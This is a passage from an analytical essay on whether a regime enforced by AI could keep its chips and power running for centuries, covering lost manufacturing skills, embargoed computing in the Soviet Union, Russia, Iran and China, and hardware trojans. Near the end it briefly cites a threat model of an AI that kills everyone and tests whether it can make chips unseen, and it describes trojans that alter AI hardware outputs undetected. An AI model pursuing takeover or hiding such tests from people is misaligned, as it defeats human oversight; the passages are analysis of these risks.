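A person or robot would also have to wash dust off the panels. Spare batteries age even when unused, so they can't be stored for 24 years. In a northern winter with 0.7 hours of full sun a day, the same server would need about 600 kilowatts of panels and probably a much larger battery.

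At their theoretical peak, three such servers could just about run the eight-billion-weight model from the earlier surveillance example on 10,000 tokens a day from each of ten million people. A model a hundred times larger would need about 230 servers and 19 megawatts of panels. Even if real machines needed several times as much power, an ordinary solar farm could supply it. A gigawatt of computing for training new models, however, would take 19 million panels and 90 gigawatt-hours of batteries at the same ratio of equipment to power, and the batteries would need replacing every twelve years.

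An AI enforcer could therefore keep running after the grid failed, if its regime had prepared for that. But the cameras, phone networks and charging stations for police robots would lose power unless they had their own solar panels and batteries across the country, and people to maintain them.

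## Can a lost manufacturing skill be recovered?

A regime can store spare chips, solar panels and fuel, but the skill to make more of them exists partly in people. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie of the University of Edinburgh, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down, and that perhaps nobody could. An AI enforcer's weights are entirely explicit, but making its chips also requires tacit knowledge.

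### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how one such skill spread between laboratories. He interviewed physicists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Even then, many first attempts failed. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why it failed, and gave up.

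Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that a laser's circuit diagram leaves out where the parts need to go. A physicist working from the diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance, which slows changes in the current, would be too high for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode, perhaps without knowing why.

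Written instructions could also be too strict. One laser design came with equations for the shape of its electrodes, which gave builders the impression that they had to machine them very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered little, and a Canadian scientist told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A regime could order its engineers to write everything down, but they could not record details whose importance they had never noticed. The laser's developers did not fully understand it, and one had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

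Experienced scientists can take decades to reproduce a result. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of sapphire that Western laboratories did not repeat until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. The *Nature* editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) treats the importance of such knowledge as an open question.

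### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and the last designers had no successors, building new weapons would be more like inventing them again than following a recipe.

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes the first attempts to copy the American bomb. They report that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. Soviet scientists trying to build the same bomb needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American project.

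These times reflect more than tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Both countries succeeded, and Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The cases suggest that recovering a lost skill can take about as long as first acquiring it. ASML took 17 years to develop EUV lithography, so recovering that skill could take a similar time.

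### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. Production stopped around 1990. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make more. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had left. Only a small pilot plant was left from the original facilities.

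The new factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 its final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, so the NNSA finished its first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

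The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, based on an article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal, attributes the problem to the new Fogbank being purer than the old. The warheads needed an impurity in the old material, and engineers had to change the process to put it back. The original workers had apparently not known that the impurity mattered, so keeping them on the payroll might not have solved the problem unless they had also kept making Fogbank in the same way.

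The NNSA denies that it forgot how to make FOGBANK. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had met the usual difficulties of starting a complex production line, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made them worse. The Center argued that bad management mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained people.

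GAO's account supports that criticism. The NNSA stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to pay for other programmes, and resumed it only in 2004. It had also dropped the idea of a substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. A better-run project might well have needed less than eight years. But the NNSA had help from three weapons laboratories and the rest of American industry, which an isolated regime would not have.

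### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. According to The Space Review, the F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program at Rocketdyne, the engine's manufacturer, set out to save as much of the technical documentation as it could, contrary to a popular story that NASA lost the plans.

The plans for the F-1 rocket engine were not enough to build another one, because workers had welded each engine by hand and each had quirks that nobody had written down. When NASA considered using similar engines again, around 2012, none of the staff at its rocket centre in Alabama had experience with kerosene engines of that size. A group of young engineers took a stored F-1 apart to learn how it worked. The special tools were gone, so they made their own. For one awkward bolt, they 3D-printed a metal adapter in less than half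 a day.

*Blast from the Past* reports that a team scanned the parts of an F-1 rocket engine to make 3D computer drawings. They then replaced the rotted seals in another engine's gas generator, the small burner that drives the fuel pumps, and fired the generator in early 2013. Some of the engineers who had worked on the original F-1 advised the team.

A small team came to understand the F-1 engine in months, but nobody has built a complete one since. Crocker's *Update on Risk Reduction Activities for a Liquid Advanced Booster* describes how two companies changed the design to use fewer parts and less hand labour, which let them avoid relearning some of the welders' skills. NASA never ordered the new engine. A regime might likewise find it easier to redesign a chip-making tool than to copy the old one exactly.

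### Polaroid film

In 2008 Polaroid announced that it would stop making instant film. A group called the Impossible Project bought the machines in the last factory, at Enschede in the Netherlands, and hired about ten of its former employees. The group had the equipment and people who knew how to run it, but it could not get the chemicals, because Polaroid had made some of them itself and suppliers had stopped producing others.

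The group had to invent a new film that worked in the old cameras. It began selling a black-and-white version in March 2010, but photographers had to shield each picture from light as it came out, and the results were unpredictable. The company now uses the Polaroid name, and its colour film still takes 10 to 15 minutes to develop, compared with a few minutes for the original.

Enschede's former staff knew how to coat and assemble film, but the people who knew how to make the ingredients had worked elsewhere. A regime that kept every employee of its fab could still have the same problem if a photoresist maker closed.

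### Can a skill fade while people still use it?

People can also lose a skill gradually, without anyone deciding to stop. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of how this happens in small populations. He wanted to explain why Tasmanians seemed to have stopped fishing and making bone tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago.

In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do somewhat worse, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is:

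Δz = −α + β (ln N + 0.58)

N is the number of learners, α is how much skill a typical copy loses, and β is how widely the copies vary. A larger group is more likely to include someone who surpasses the teacher. The skill survives only if the number of learners is at least:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.58)

If α is eight times β, the skill needs about 1,700 learners. A harder skill, with a ratio of ten, needs about 12,000. The skill of the best learner, like the lifetime of the longest-lived chip, increases only slowly as the number of learners or chips grows. This is why both this calculation and the one for how long a fleet of chips lasts contain a logarithm.

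Critics of Henrich's model doubt both its Tasmanian example and its assumptions. Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied in 2006 that simple tools may have suited the Tasmanians' way of getting food. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents and other relatives instead of seeking out the best practitioner. They also found no consistent evidence that larger populations had more complex tools. In the model's favour, larger groups of volunteers have preserved complex designs better than small ones in laboratory games.

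A fab's manuals, measurements and machine records should make copying a skill much more accurate than it was in Tasmania. Some modern skills survive with few practitioners. In 1995 Mackenzie and Spinardi counted no more than a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapon designers in the United States, and the number was shrinking.

### How many people does modern industry need?

Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain modern industry are little more than guesses. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross suggested in 2010 that maintaining current technology would take at least 100 million people. Elon Musk has often said that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million. In 2020, the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compared the hours of work that Martian settlers would need to do with the hours they would have. He calculated that 110 people would be enough to survive,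 but survival does not require a chip industry.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. In a debate with Cotra, Lee argues that about that many would be needed even if AI directed everyone in society through cameras and earpieces. Machines might do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, but someone would have to be there for the rest, and the same is true of work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work.

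Neither of them has a count to rely on, and Cotra would like someone to map which human jobs the AI supply chain requires. No country makes leading-edge chips without foreign suppliers, but this doesn't show that a large country couldn't, because countries also trade when it is cheaper.

### How chipmakers move a skill

Chip companies have to transfer tacit knowledge whenever they open a fab. Intel's engineers used to adjust a manufacturing process when they moved it to a new site, and yields there were often lower. Intel responded with a method called Copy Exactly!, in which the new fab copies everything that might affect the chips, down to the dimensions of the pipes. Engineers then compare the two sites' machines, wafers and finished chips until they match. Staff from the new fab also train at the original one.

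Intel's Copy Exactly method lets the company copy details even when nobody understands why they matter. It would have preserved the impurity that Fogbank depended on, as long as the ingredients came from the same source. But it requires a working fab to copy and people who know how to run it.

TSMC relied heavily on experienced staff when it built its first Arizona fab. It sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training, many of them for a year or more. In July 2023 it postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because Arizona had too few workers with the skills to install the equipment, and it brought in more technicians from Taiwan. By the summer of 2024, about half of its 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

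Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, said in October 2024 that the yield, or share of usable chips, at its American plant was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. In January 2025, after mass production had begun, the company described the yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. These are TSMC's own figures, but they suggest that a chipmaker can move this knowledge overseas within a few years if it also moves the people. They don't show how long the transfer would take without those people.

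### If the whole chip workforce vanished

Lee's thought experiment imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, and doubts that AI systems would have the missing knowledge.

Cotra's first reply is that companies would already have trained AI on the tacit work, because automating it is profitable. Lee questions how profitable it would be, since a fab might not run much faster without its staff. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more fabs. TSMC's delay in Arizona supports the idea that a shortage of skilled people holds back new fabs.

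An AI trained on the work of skilled staff would learn much that they could not put into words. If it had watched them every time they worked on the capacitor in a TEA laser, for example, it would know where to put it. But it could not learn the effect of an impurity that nobody measured and never varied, and this gap might go unnoticed until a supplier changed its materials. Automating the work of a small supplier, such as a maker of glass cloth for chip packages, is also less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs eventually.

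Cotra's second reply is that a capable enough AI could relearn the work from textbooks and experiments, though it would do it badly at first. Collins has doubted that machines can acquire all kinds of tacit knowledge. According to Taber's (2013) review of one of his books, Collins thinks some of this knowledge, such as laboratory craft, belongs to a society rather than to individuals. But the book came out in 2010, long before AI could discuss a faulty machine with a technician.

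Experiments take time, however fast an AI can think. A leading-edge wafer spends three to four months in the fab. If a mistake showed up only in the finished chip, ten attempts in sequence would take about three years. Engineers can find many mistakes sooner by measuring wafers between steps, and they can test several settings at once. Decades therefore seems too long an estimate for a mature fab with all its machines intact. Lee could be right about a leading-edge fab, because its EUV machines also need parts from suppliers whose staff would have vanished too.

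### Losing one skill at a time

A long-lived regime is less likely to lose all its experts at once than to lose them gradually, as a specialist dies without a trained successor or a supplier closes. Suppose that making its chips takes 1,000 separate skills and that each has a 0.1% chance of disappearing in any year. The regime would lose one skill a year on average. If losses are independent and each takes T years to recover, the chance that no skill is missing at a given moment is:

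P = exp(−T)

If recovering each skill took eight years, as it did with Fogbank, that chance would be only 0.03%, so the fab would almost never be able to run. If AI could recover each skill in a month, the chance would be 92%, and a modest stock of chips would cover the gaps. The inputs are invented, but the result shows why the speed of relearning matters so much over centuries, since a regime can't prevent every loss for that long.

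A regime in power would also have an advantage over the AI systems in most discussions of this problem, since it could openly test whether its AI can make chips and keep its human experts until the AI passes. In a post on what would happen if an AI killed everyone, AI Impacts describes the knowledge behind chip-making as "local and illegible", and argues that the AI would be gambling with its own survival unless it had first tested whether it could do the work. Humans might notice such tests. A commenter objected that the post overlooks obvious ways for the AI to reduce its difficulties.

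One such test could settle much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. An operator would give an AI a working mature fab, its manuals and its machine records, along with inexperienced people to carry out its instructions. Nobody who had worked in the fab or for its suppliers could help. Using people instead of robots would test the AI's knowledge separately from robots' dexterity. Cotra's view would look much stronger if the AI reached normal yields within a few production runs, and Lee's would look much stronger if it was still failing after several years.

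The operator should then repeat the test without the machine records, to find out whether the AI can relearn a skill or only reproduce a recorded one. The operator should also change the source of a few materials without telling the AI, because this would reveal a hidden dependence like Fogbank's.

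## How have countries kept computing going under embargo?

Several countries have had to find or make computers after foreign suppliers refused to sell to them. The Soviet Union copied Western machines, Russia and Iran have bought through middlemen, and China is building its own chip industry. All of these countries have obtained foreign designs fairly easily, but not the ability to manufacture them.

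### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. In the 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy the System/360, a family of computers IBM announced in 1964. A program written for one IBM model could run on the others, while most Soviet computers were incompatible even with each other. The Soviet version was named Ryad. The date of the decision is unclear. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, writes that a senior official leaked the decision around 1964, while the official history dates it to December 1969.

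Soviet planners hoped that copying a proven IBM design would save time and let them use IBM's software. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) called the idea sound but found the programme at least three years late. A leading Soviet scientist had estimated the development cost at 10 billion roubles ($13.8 billion at the official exchange rate), compared with about $5 billion for IBM's original. Soviet sources put the number of people working on it across the Eastern bloc at 300,000, whereas the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000.

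The main obstacle was a shortage of parts. Building 3,000 of the simplest Ryad machines a year would have taken 50 to 60 million integrated circuits, but the country made only 30 to 40 million in 1972, and the armed forces needed many of those. The country also made hardly any of the magnetic disk drives that every machine required. One mid-sized Ryad cost about $1.2 million, five times as much as the IBM model it resembled.

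By 1998, the Eastern bloc had built more than 15,000 of these mainframes for civilian and military users. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey of the project, describes them as backward by Western standards but still of considerable economic importance.

### What a copied chip leaves out

Soviet engineers copied chips as well as computers. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how the engineer Boris Malin brought home an early Texas Instruments chip after a year studying in Pennsylvania. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, ordered his engineers to copy it. To copy a chip, engineers remove its cover, trace the pattern under a microscope, strip off the top layer, trace the next one, and turn the drawings into masks.

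The drawings show where the metal, insulation and silicon ended up, but not how hot the furnace was, how long the wafer stayed in it, or how workers cleaned the wafer between steps. A factory has to find those settings for itself, and small errors can ruin most of its chips.

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reports that the first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to those of a popular Texas Instruments series, but production problems forced the engineers to change the design. They added an extra transistor to each circuit to make another one switch off faster. American manufacturers could solve the same problem by adding gold to selected parts of the chip, which required finer control over masks and furnaces. The CIA thought Soviet factories may have lacked that control.

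Differences in the chips also caused software problems. IBM's microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside the processor, was written for the response times of IBM's circuits. Soviet circuits had different response times, so programmers had to write new microcode. Western experts judged that copying IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them.

Published research could also mislead engineers who were copying foreign technology. Western journals had praised circuit boards with many layers, and Soviet engineers gave one of their largest computers 12-layer boards. American designers had mostly settled for four layers or fewer on comparable boards, because each extra layer caused more defects. The Soviet engineers may not have known that Western enthusiasm for many layers had faded.

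The CIA concluded that IBM's technical documents had helped the Soviet Union more than IBM's machines had. It had already noted in a 1973 report that having a machine to inspect did not reduce the work of getting from a laboratory to mass production. A regime that wants to be able to rebuild its chip industry should therefore keep its process records as carefully as its designs.

### Smuggled tools and a growing gap

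The Soviet Union also obtained Western chip-making tools, which contain some of the manufacturing knowledge missing from a finished chip. In the CIA's *Technology for Peace* (1984), director William Casey wrote that the Soviet Union had equipped Zelenograd, its main chip-making centre, from scratch with Western technology. The agency had identified some 300 firms in more than 30 countries that diverted restricted goods. Customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized several advanced computers and 30 tons of related equipment, but Casey said that much larger quantities had got through.

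Estimates conflict on how far the Soviet Union caught up. Casey said its lag in microelectronics had shrunk from ten years in the mid-1970s to about five. In its 1980 report, the CIA put the lag in general-purpose computers at about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected it to grow. It predicted that by the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using machines comparable to Western ones from the early 1970s. Both could be right, since a country can improve its best chips without making enough of them for its computers. Casey was also arguing for stricter controls, and the National Academies warned that the evidence on Soviet acquisitions was fragmentary.

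A copier starts late, because it has to wait for the original. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a country that is L years behind has chips with fewer transistors by a factor of:

2^(L/2)

A seven-year lag means 11 times fewer transistors, and a fifteen-year lag means about 180 times fewer. The lag tends to grow as chips become more complex, because engineers have more connections to trace and more process steps to rediscover.

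Copying also became a habit in the Soviet chip industry. According to Asia Times (2022), engineers at Zelenograd who wanted to develop their own design in the 1980s were told to drop it and copy an American chip. The historian Chris Miller, in Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, adds that American companies, unlike the Soviet industry, had a vast civilian market to pay for research and a supply chain that drew on Asia and Europe.

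### Russia since 2022

Russia designs two families of general-purpose processors, Baikal and Elbrus, but relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make the advanced models. TSMC stopped supplying them after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's own fabs could not replace TSMC, since the largest, Mikron, works at 90 nanometres and above, while the newest Elbrus chips need a 16-nanometre process. Russia also had difficulty packaging chips, and in 2024 the newspaper Vedomosti reported that more than half of the Baikal processors packaged there were defective.

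Deliveries of Russia's Elbrus chips resumed in 2026 after a four-year gap, according to CNews' *В России реанимировано производство «железа» на «Эльбрусах»* (2026). The embargo had cut off supply until the designer found a manufacturer in an unnamed "friendly country".

Russia also buys foreign chips through third countries. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used customs records to trace more than $108 million of Nvidia products that reached Russia after the invasion. Faisal (2026) reports in *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions* that they passed through more than 300 companies in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and Finland. According to Morales (2026), in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*, most of these companies shipped goods only once, so blacklisting them afterwards would achieve little. Ukraine has found some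 of the chips in the wreckage of drones and cruise missiles.

At $30,000 each, $108 million would buy 3,600 H100s, less than a quarter of the number Meta used to train Llama 3. The real shipments included smaller products, such as Jetson modules. But an AI enforcer that only ran a finished model might not need more. The eight-billion-weight model in the earlier surveillance example would need about 270 H100s, running at their theoretical peak, to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of Russia's roughly 144 million people. A model a hundred times larger would need about 27,000, far more than these records show.

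The United States keeps trying to close such routes. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes a Chinese reseller that offered to ship advanced Nvidia servers from Malaysia to Russia. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced licensing requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

Russia's attempt to make its own lithography machines is much further behind. According to Dexter's *Россия запускает литографы в серию* (2026), the first series-built machine for 350-nanometre chips was due to reach its customer in December 2026. Leading chipmakers used that process in the mid-1990s. Russia and Belarus have also built a prototype for 130 nanometres, the most advanced process around 2001. The industry minister said in RIA Novosti's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026) that acceptance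 tests would begin in the autumn and finish by the end of the year. The ministry had written a specification for a 90-nanometre machine and was choosing a contractor.

Besides lithography, the programme covers materials and masks. In *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф* (Dexter, 2026), a deputy prime minister says that Russia has learned to make about 60 critical chip-making materials in three years. A new centre in Zelenograd is meant to produce masks, eventually for 28-nanometre chips. These are officials' statements about their own programme, and a prototype that passes its tests may still be far from running reliably in a fab.

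A 130-nanometre fab could still be useful to a regime with no faster rivals. A chip the size of Google's first TPU would hold about a twentieth as many circuits at 130 nanometres as it did at 28:

(28 / 130)² ≈ 0.046

By that scaling, reading the messages of ten million people would take about 4,300 such chips instead of 200, before allowing for their slower clocks. They would use far more electricity, but a country could supply it.

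### Iran's borrowed processors

Iran has been under American sanctions for most of the time since 1979 and has no fab that can make modern processors, so it builds its supercomputers from foreign chips. In 2007 Amirkabir University in Tehran announced one with 216 AMD processor cores, although American law barred AMD from selling to Iran. In 2021 the university opened the Simorgh supercomputer, with a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops, or 560 trillion calculations a second. The world's fastest computer at the time, Japan's Fugaku, was almost 800 times as fast. One server with eight H100s has about the same theoretical peak speed as Simorgh at the high precision that scientists use.

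Suppliers have sometimes borne much of the cost of the embargo on Iran. In 2017 the Chinese company ZTE agreed to pay penalties of up to $1.19 billion over illegal exports, mainly to Iran. It had shipped Iran about $32 million of American equipment.

Iran's best-known case of reuse is its fleet of American F-14 fighters. It received 79 before the revolution and kept some flying for more than forty years by stripping others for parts, making simple parts and smuggling in the rest. The United States shredded many of its own retired F-14s to keep their parts from reaching Iran. Iran could do this with a small fleet of aircraft built to be repaired, unlike accelerators.

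These examples all predate the 2026 war with Iran, so they are a poor guide to how much computing the country has now. They do show that a state without a chip industry can keep a modest amount of computing going for decades, as long as someone abroad is willing to sell to it.

### China without EUV machines

China has never received an EUV machine, because the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to export one there. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print through a layer of water to get a sharper image. A single exposure is still too coarse for the finest patterns, so SMIC splits them across several. Each exposure adds steps and has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres, which raises costs and the chance of defects.

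In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, about five years after TSMC began mass-producing chips of that class. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for comparable chips and that its yield was less than a third as high. The newspaper later reported that the yield of Huawei's newest AI chips had doubled in a year to nearly 40% by early 2025.

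An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That was a small number for a country competing with the United States, but a regime with a million accelerators would need only half as many to replace a tenth of them each year. Some of Huawei's AI chips contained dies that TSMC had made for a middleman, so the total overstates what China could produce alone.

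China is also trying to replace the foreign machines. Its first home-grown immersion DUV lithography machines have gone into production for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives the planned output as about five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Five a year is very few for an industry of China's size, but it would equip one mature fab within a few years. Chinese companies are much stronger in the machines that etch wafers and deposit films.

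EUV is further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light. Hiring those engineers gave China some of the knowledge that Soviet copiers lacked, but James notes that the prototype had made no chips by August 2026. Huawei's Richard Yu has since confirmed that China is developing the technology (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). Jo warns against reading too much into such announcements (*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026).

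One measure of the gap is the power of the light source. A Shanghai start-up has shown a 15-watt source and says that 90% of it is Chinese. It is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's recent machines have sources of about 500 watts and expose around 220 wafers an hour. If output is proportional to power, a machine with the Chinese source would manage about seven:

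220 × 15 / 500 = 6.6

No commercial chipmaker could compete at that speed. But the regime that needs 100,000 accelerators a year has to process only about 3,600 wafers. At 15 EUV layers per wafer, the exposures would take a single machine about 8,200 hours, or most of a year. Two or three slow machines would be enough if they ran reliably. Long-term stability is among the problems the start-up has yet to solve.

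### When foreign engineers stop coming

China still depends on foreign companies to maintain many of the chipmaking machines it has bought. In October 2022 new American rules barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC, a large maker of memory chips. YMTC kept producing and has since introduced denser chips. This suggests a large fab can survive the loss of some of its service engineers. But YMTC could still turn to Japanese and Chinese suppliers, so its case doesn't show what would happen if every supplier withdrew.

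A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would go further. Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) explains that it would press allies to adopt American limits on chip-making exports to China or face American controls on their own tools. It would also end repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese factories. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk.

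The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and America's allies oppose it. The Dutch government called its reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), from Chinese state media, quotes the Dutch prime minister calling the bill "extremely unwise". ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An embargo on servicing requires the supplier's government to give up that income, and it would give China even more reason to train its own engineers and make its own parts.

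### Slowed and taxed

None of these embargoes stopped a country from using computers. CoCom outlasted the Soviet Union, ending in 1994, but Soviet factories were still building mainframes when the state collapsed. The embargoes did delay computers and make them scarcer and more expensive. Russia waited four years for its Elbrus chips, SMIC's customers paid about 50% more than TSMC's, and a Soviet ministry could pay five times the American price for a computer.

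The Soviet Union, Russia, Iran and China have all had outside help. The Soviet Union had East German engineers and Western tools, Russia has help from China, and Iran has had dealers in the Gulf. China comes closest to self-sufficiency, with a huge home market and thousands of engineers, but its best chips still come from fabs equipped largely with foreign machines. These cases are good evidence that a leaky embargo doesn't stop computing. Since none of the four countries has been completely isolated, they are only weak evidence about what would happen under complete isolation.

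### A regime with no outside

A regime that ruled the whole world could not smuggle anything or copy anyone, because nobody outside it would be making chips. The Soviet Union avoided much of the risk by copying IBM, which had already found out which designs worked. A world regime that wanted a new process, perhaps because a material had run out, would have to go through the failed attempts itself.

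The regime would start from a much stronger position than the embargoed states, however. ASML, TSMC and their suppliers would all be inside its borders, along with their staff and records. It would have to keep an existing industry running, while the embargoed states have had to build one. If a war of conquest destroyed the leading fabs, the regime would be closer to the Soviet position, with finished chips and documents to study but no foreign toolmaker to buy from.

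The CIA expected Soviet industrial practice to freeze the Ryad design while IBM moved on, which was a serious weakness for a country trying to keep up. A regime that wanted nothing to change would have no advancing technology to keep up with, and a frozen design would be an advantage because its engineers could spend decades improving the yield of one chip.

As with slow, long-life hardware, the regime would have to keep newer chips away from its opponents, and past smuggling suggests this could be hard. The United States and its allies could not keep $108 million of Nvidia products out of Russia, and a world regime would face the same kind of dealers inside its own territory. But it would have more control over production. Nvidia's customers bought those chips legally before someone resold them, whereas a regime that owned the only advanced fab could count every chip that left it. Chips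 made before it took power would be harder to find, although they would wear out too.

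## Can an opponent tamper with the chips or the repairs?

An opponent who couldn't get fast chips out of a regime's fab might instead tamper with the chips the regime uses. Even an AI enforcer with no internet connection needs new parts. The regime with a million accelerators would take in 100,000 new ones a year, or 100 million over a thousand years, along with power supplies, switches and pumps. People who could alter these parts would handle every delivery. Even if the regime ruled the whole world and these people were all its subjects, some of them might still want it gone.

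### Points of entry

Engineers call a hidden malicious change to a chip or circuit board a hardware trojan. An attacker can insert one during design, before anything is manufactured. Designers rely on software to turn a circuit's description into a layout, and they buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) lists bought-in blocks, malicious employees and hackers among the risks at this stage.

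The finished design goes to the fab as a file. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to that file could change it, and the rest of the fab would then produce the altered chip as usual. Later, a packaging plant could swap one die for another, and anyone who handles a shipment could open the box and tamper with the hardware. Firmware updates can change how a machine behaves without anyone touching it. A repair technician could alter the machine while it is open or install a compromised spare part.

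If a regime froze its chip design for centuries, an opponent's change to the master files could reappear in every new chip. But inspectors could compare every new batch with the same trusted reference, which is harder when the design changes every year.

### Triggers and effects

A typical trojan has a trigger, which determines when it acts, and a payload, which does the damage. The trigger might be a rare input, an unusual state inside the chip, or a count of events. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that responds to only one of the 2ⁿ combinations of n signals. With 64 signals, a tester who tried a billion combinations a second would need this long to try them all:

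2⁶⁴ / 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years

*TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts trojans by whether they change what the chip does, leak information, stop the chip from working, or make it perform worse. With the last type, someone could alter a batch of chips so that they wore out early. The failures might look much like those of Titan's resistors, and the regime might never suspect sabotage.

A change in function would be more dangerous in an AI enforcer. According to *HAMLOCK* (2025), a trojan in AI hardware can respond to signals inside a neural network and change the network's answer. A regime that checked only its enforcer's weights could therefore miss the trojan.

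### Hiding a trojan and finding it

Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker can tamper with a chip without adding any circuitry. Chipmakers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how it conducts. The researchers changed the dopants in existing transistors, so the wiring still looked as the designer intended. They tried this on the design of a random number generator in Intel processors, according to the security news site Threatpost. In a 2014 extended version of their paper, the researchers noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice.

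Dopant changes can only alter existing circuits, which leaves little room for a complex trigger. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) explains that ordinary tests are therefore more likely to expose them. A more complex trigger is harder to find with tests but easier to see under a microscope. The trojan in *A2* largely avoided this trade-off by using analogue effects (voltages that build up gradually) instead of hundreds of digital gates, and needed as little as one added gate. The researchers built a processor containing the trojan. A program written to trigger it could take full control of the machine, but a range of standard test programs did not set it off. *T-TER* (2019) proposed routing wires around the most sensitive signals as a defence, so that any tampering shows.

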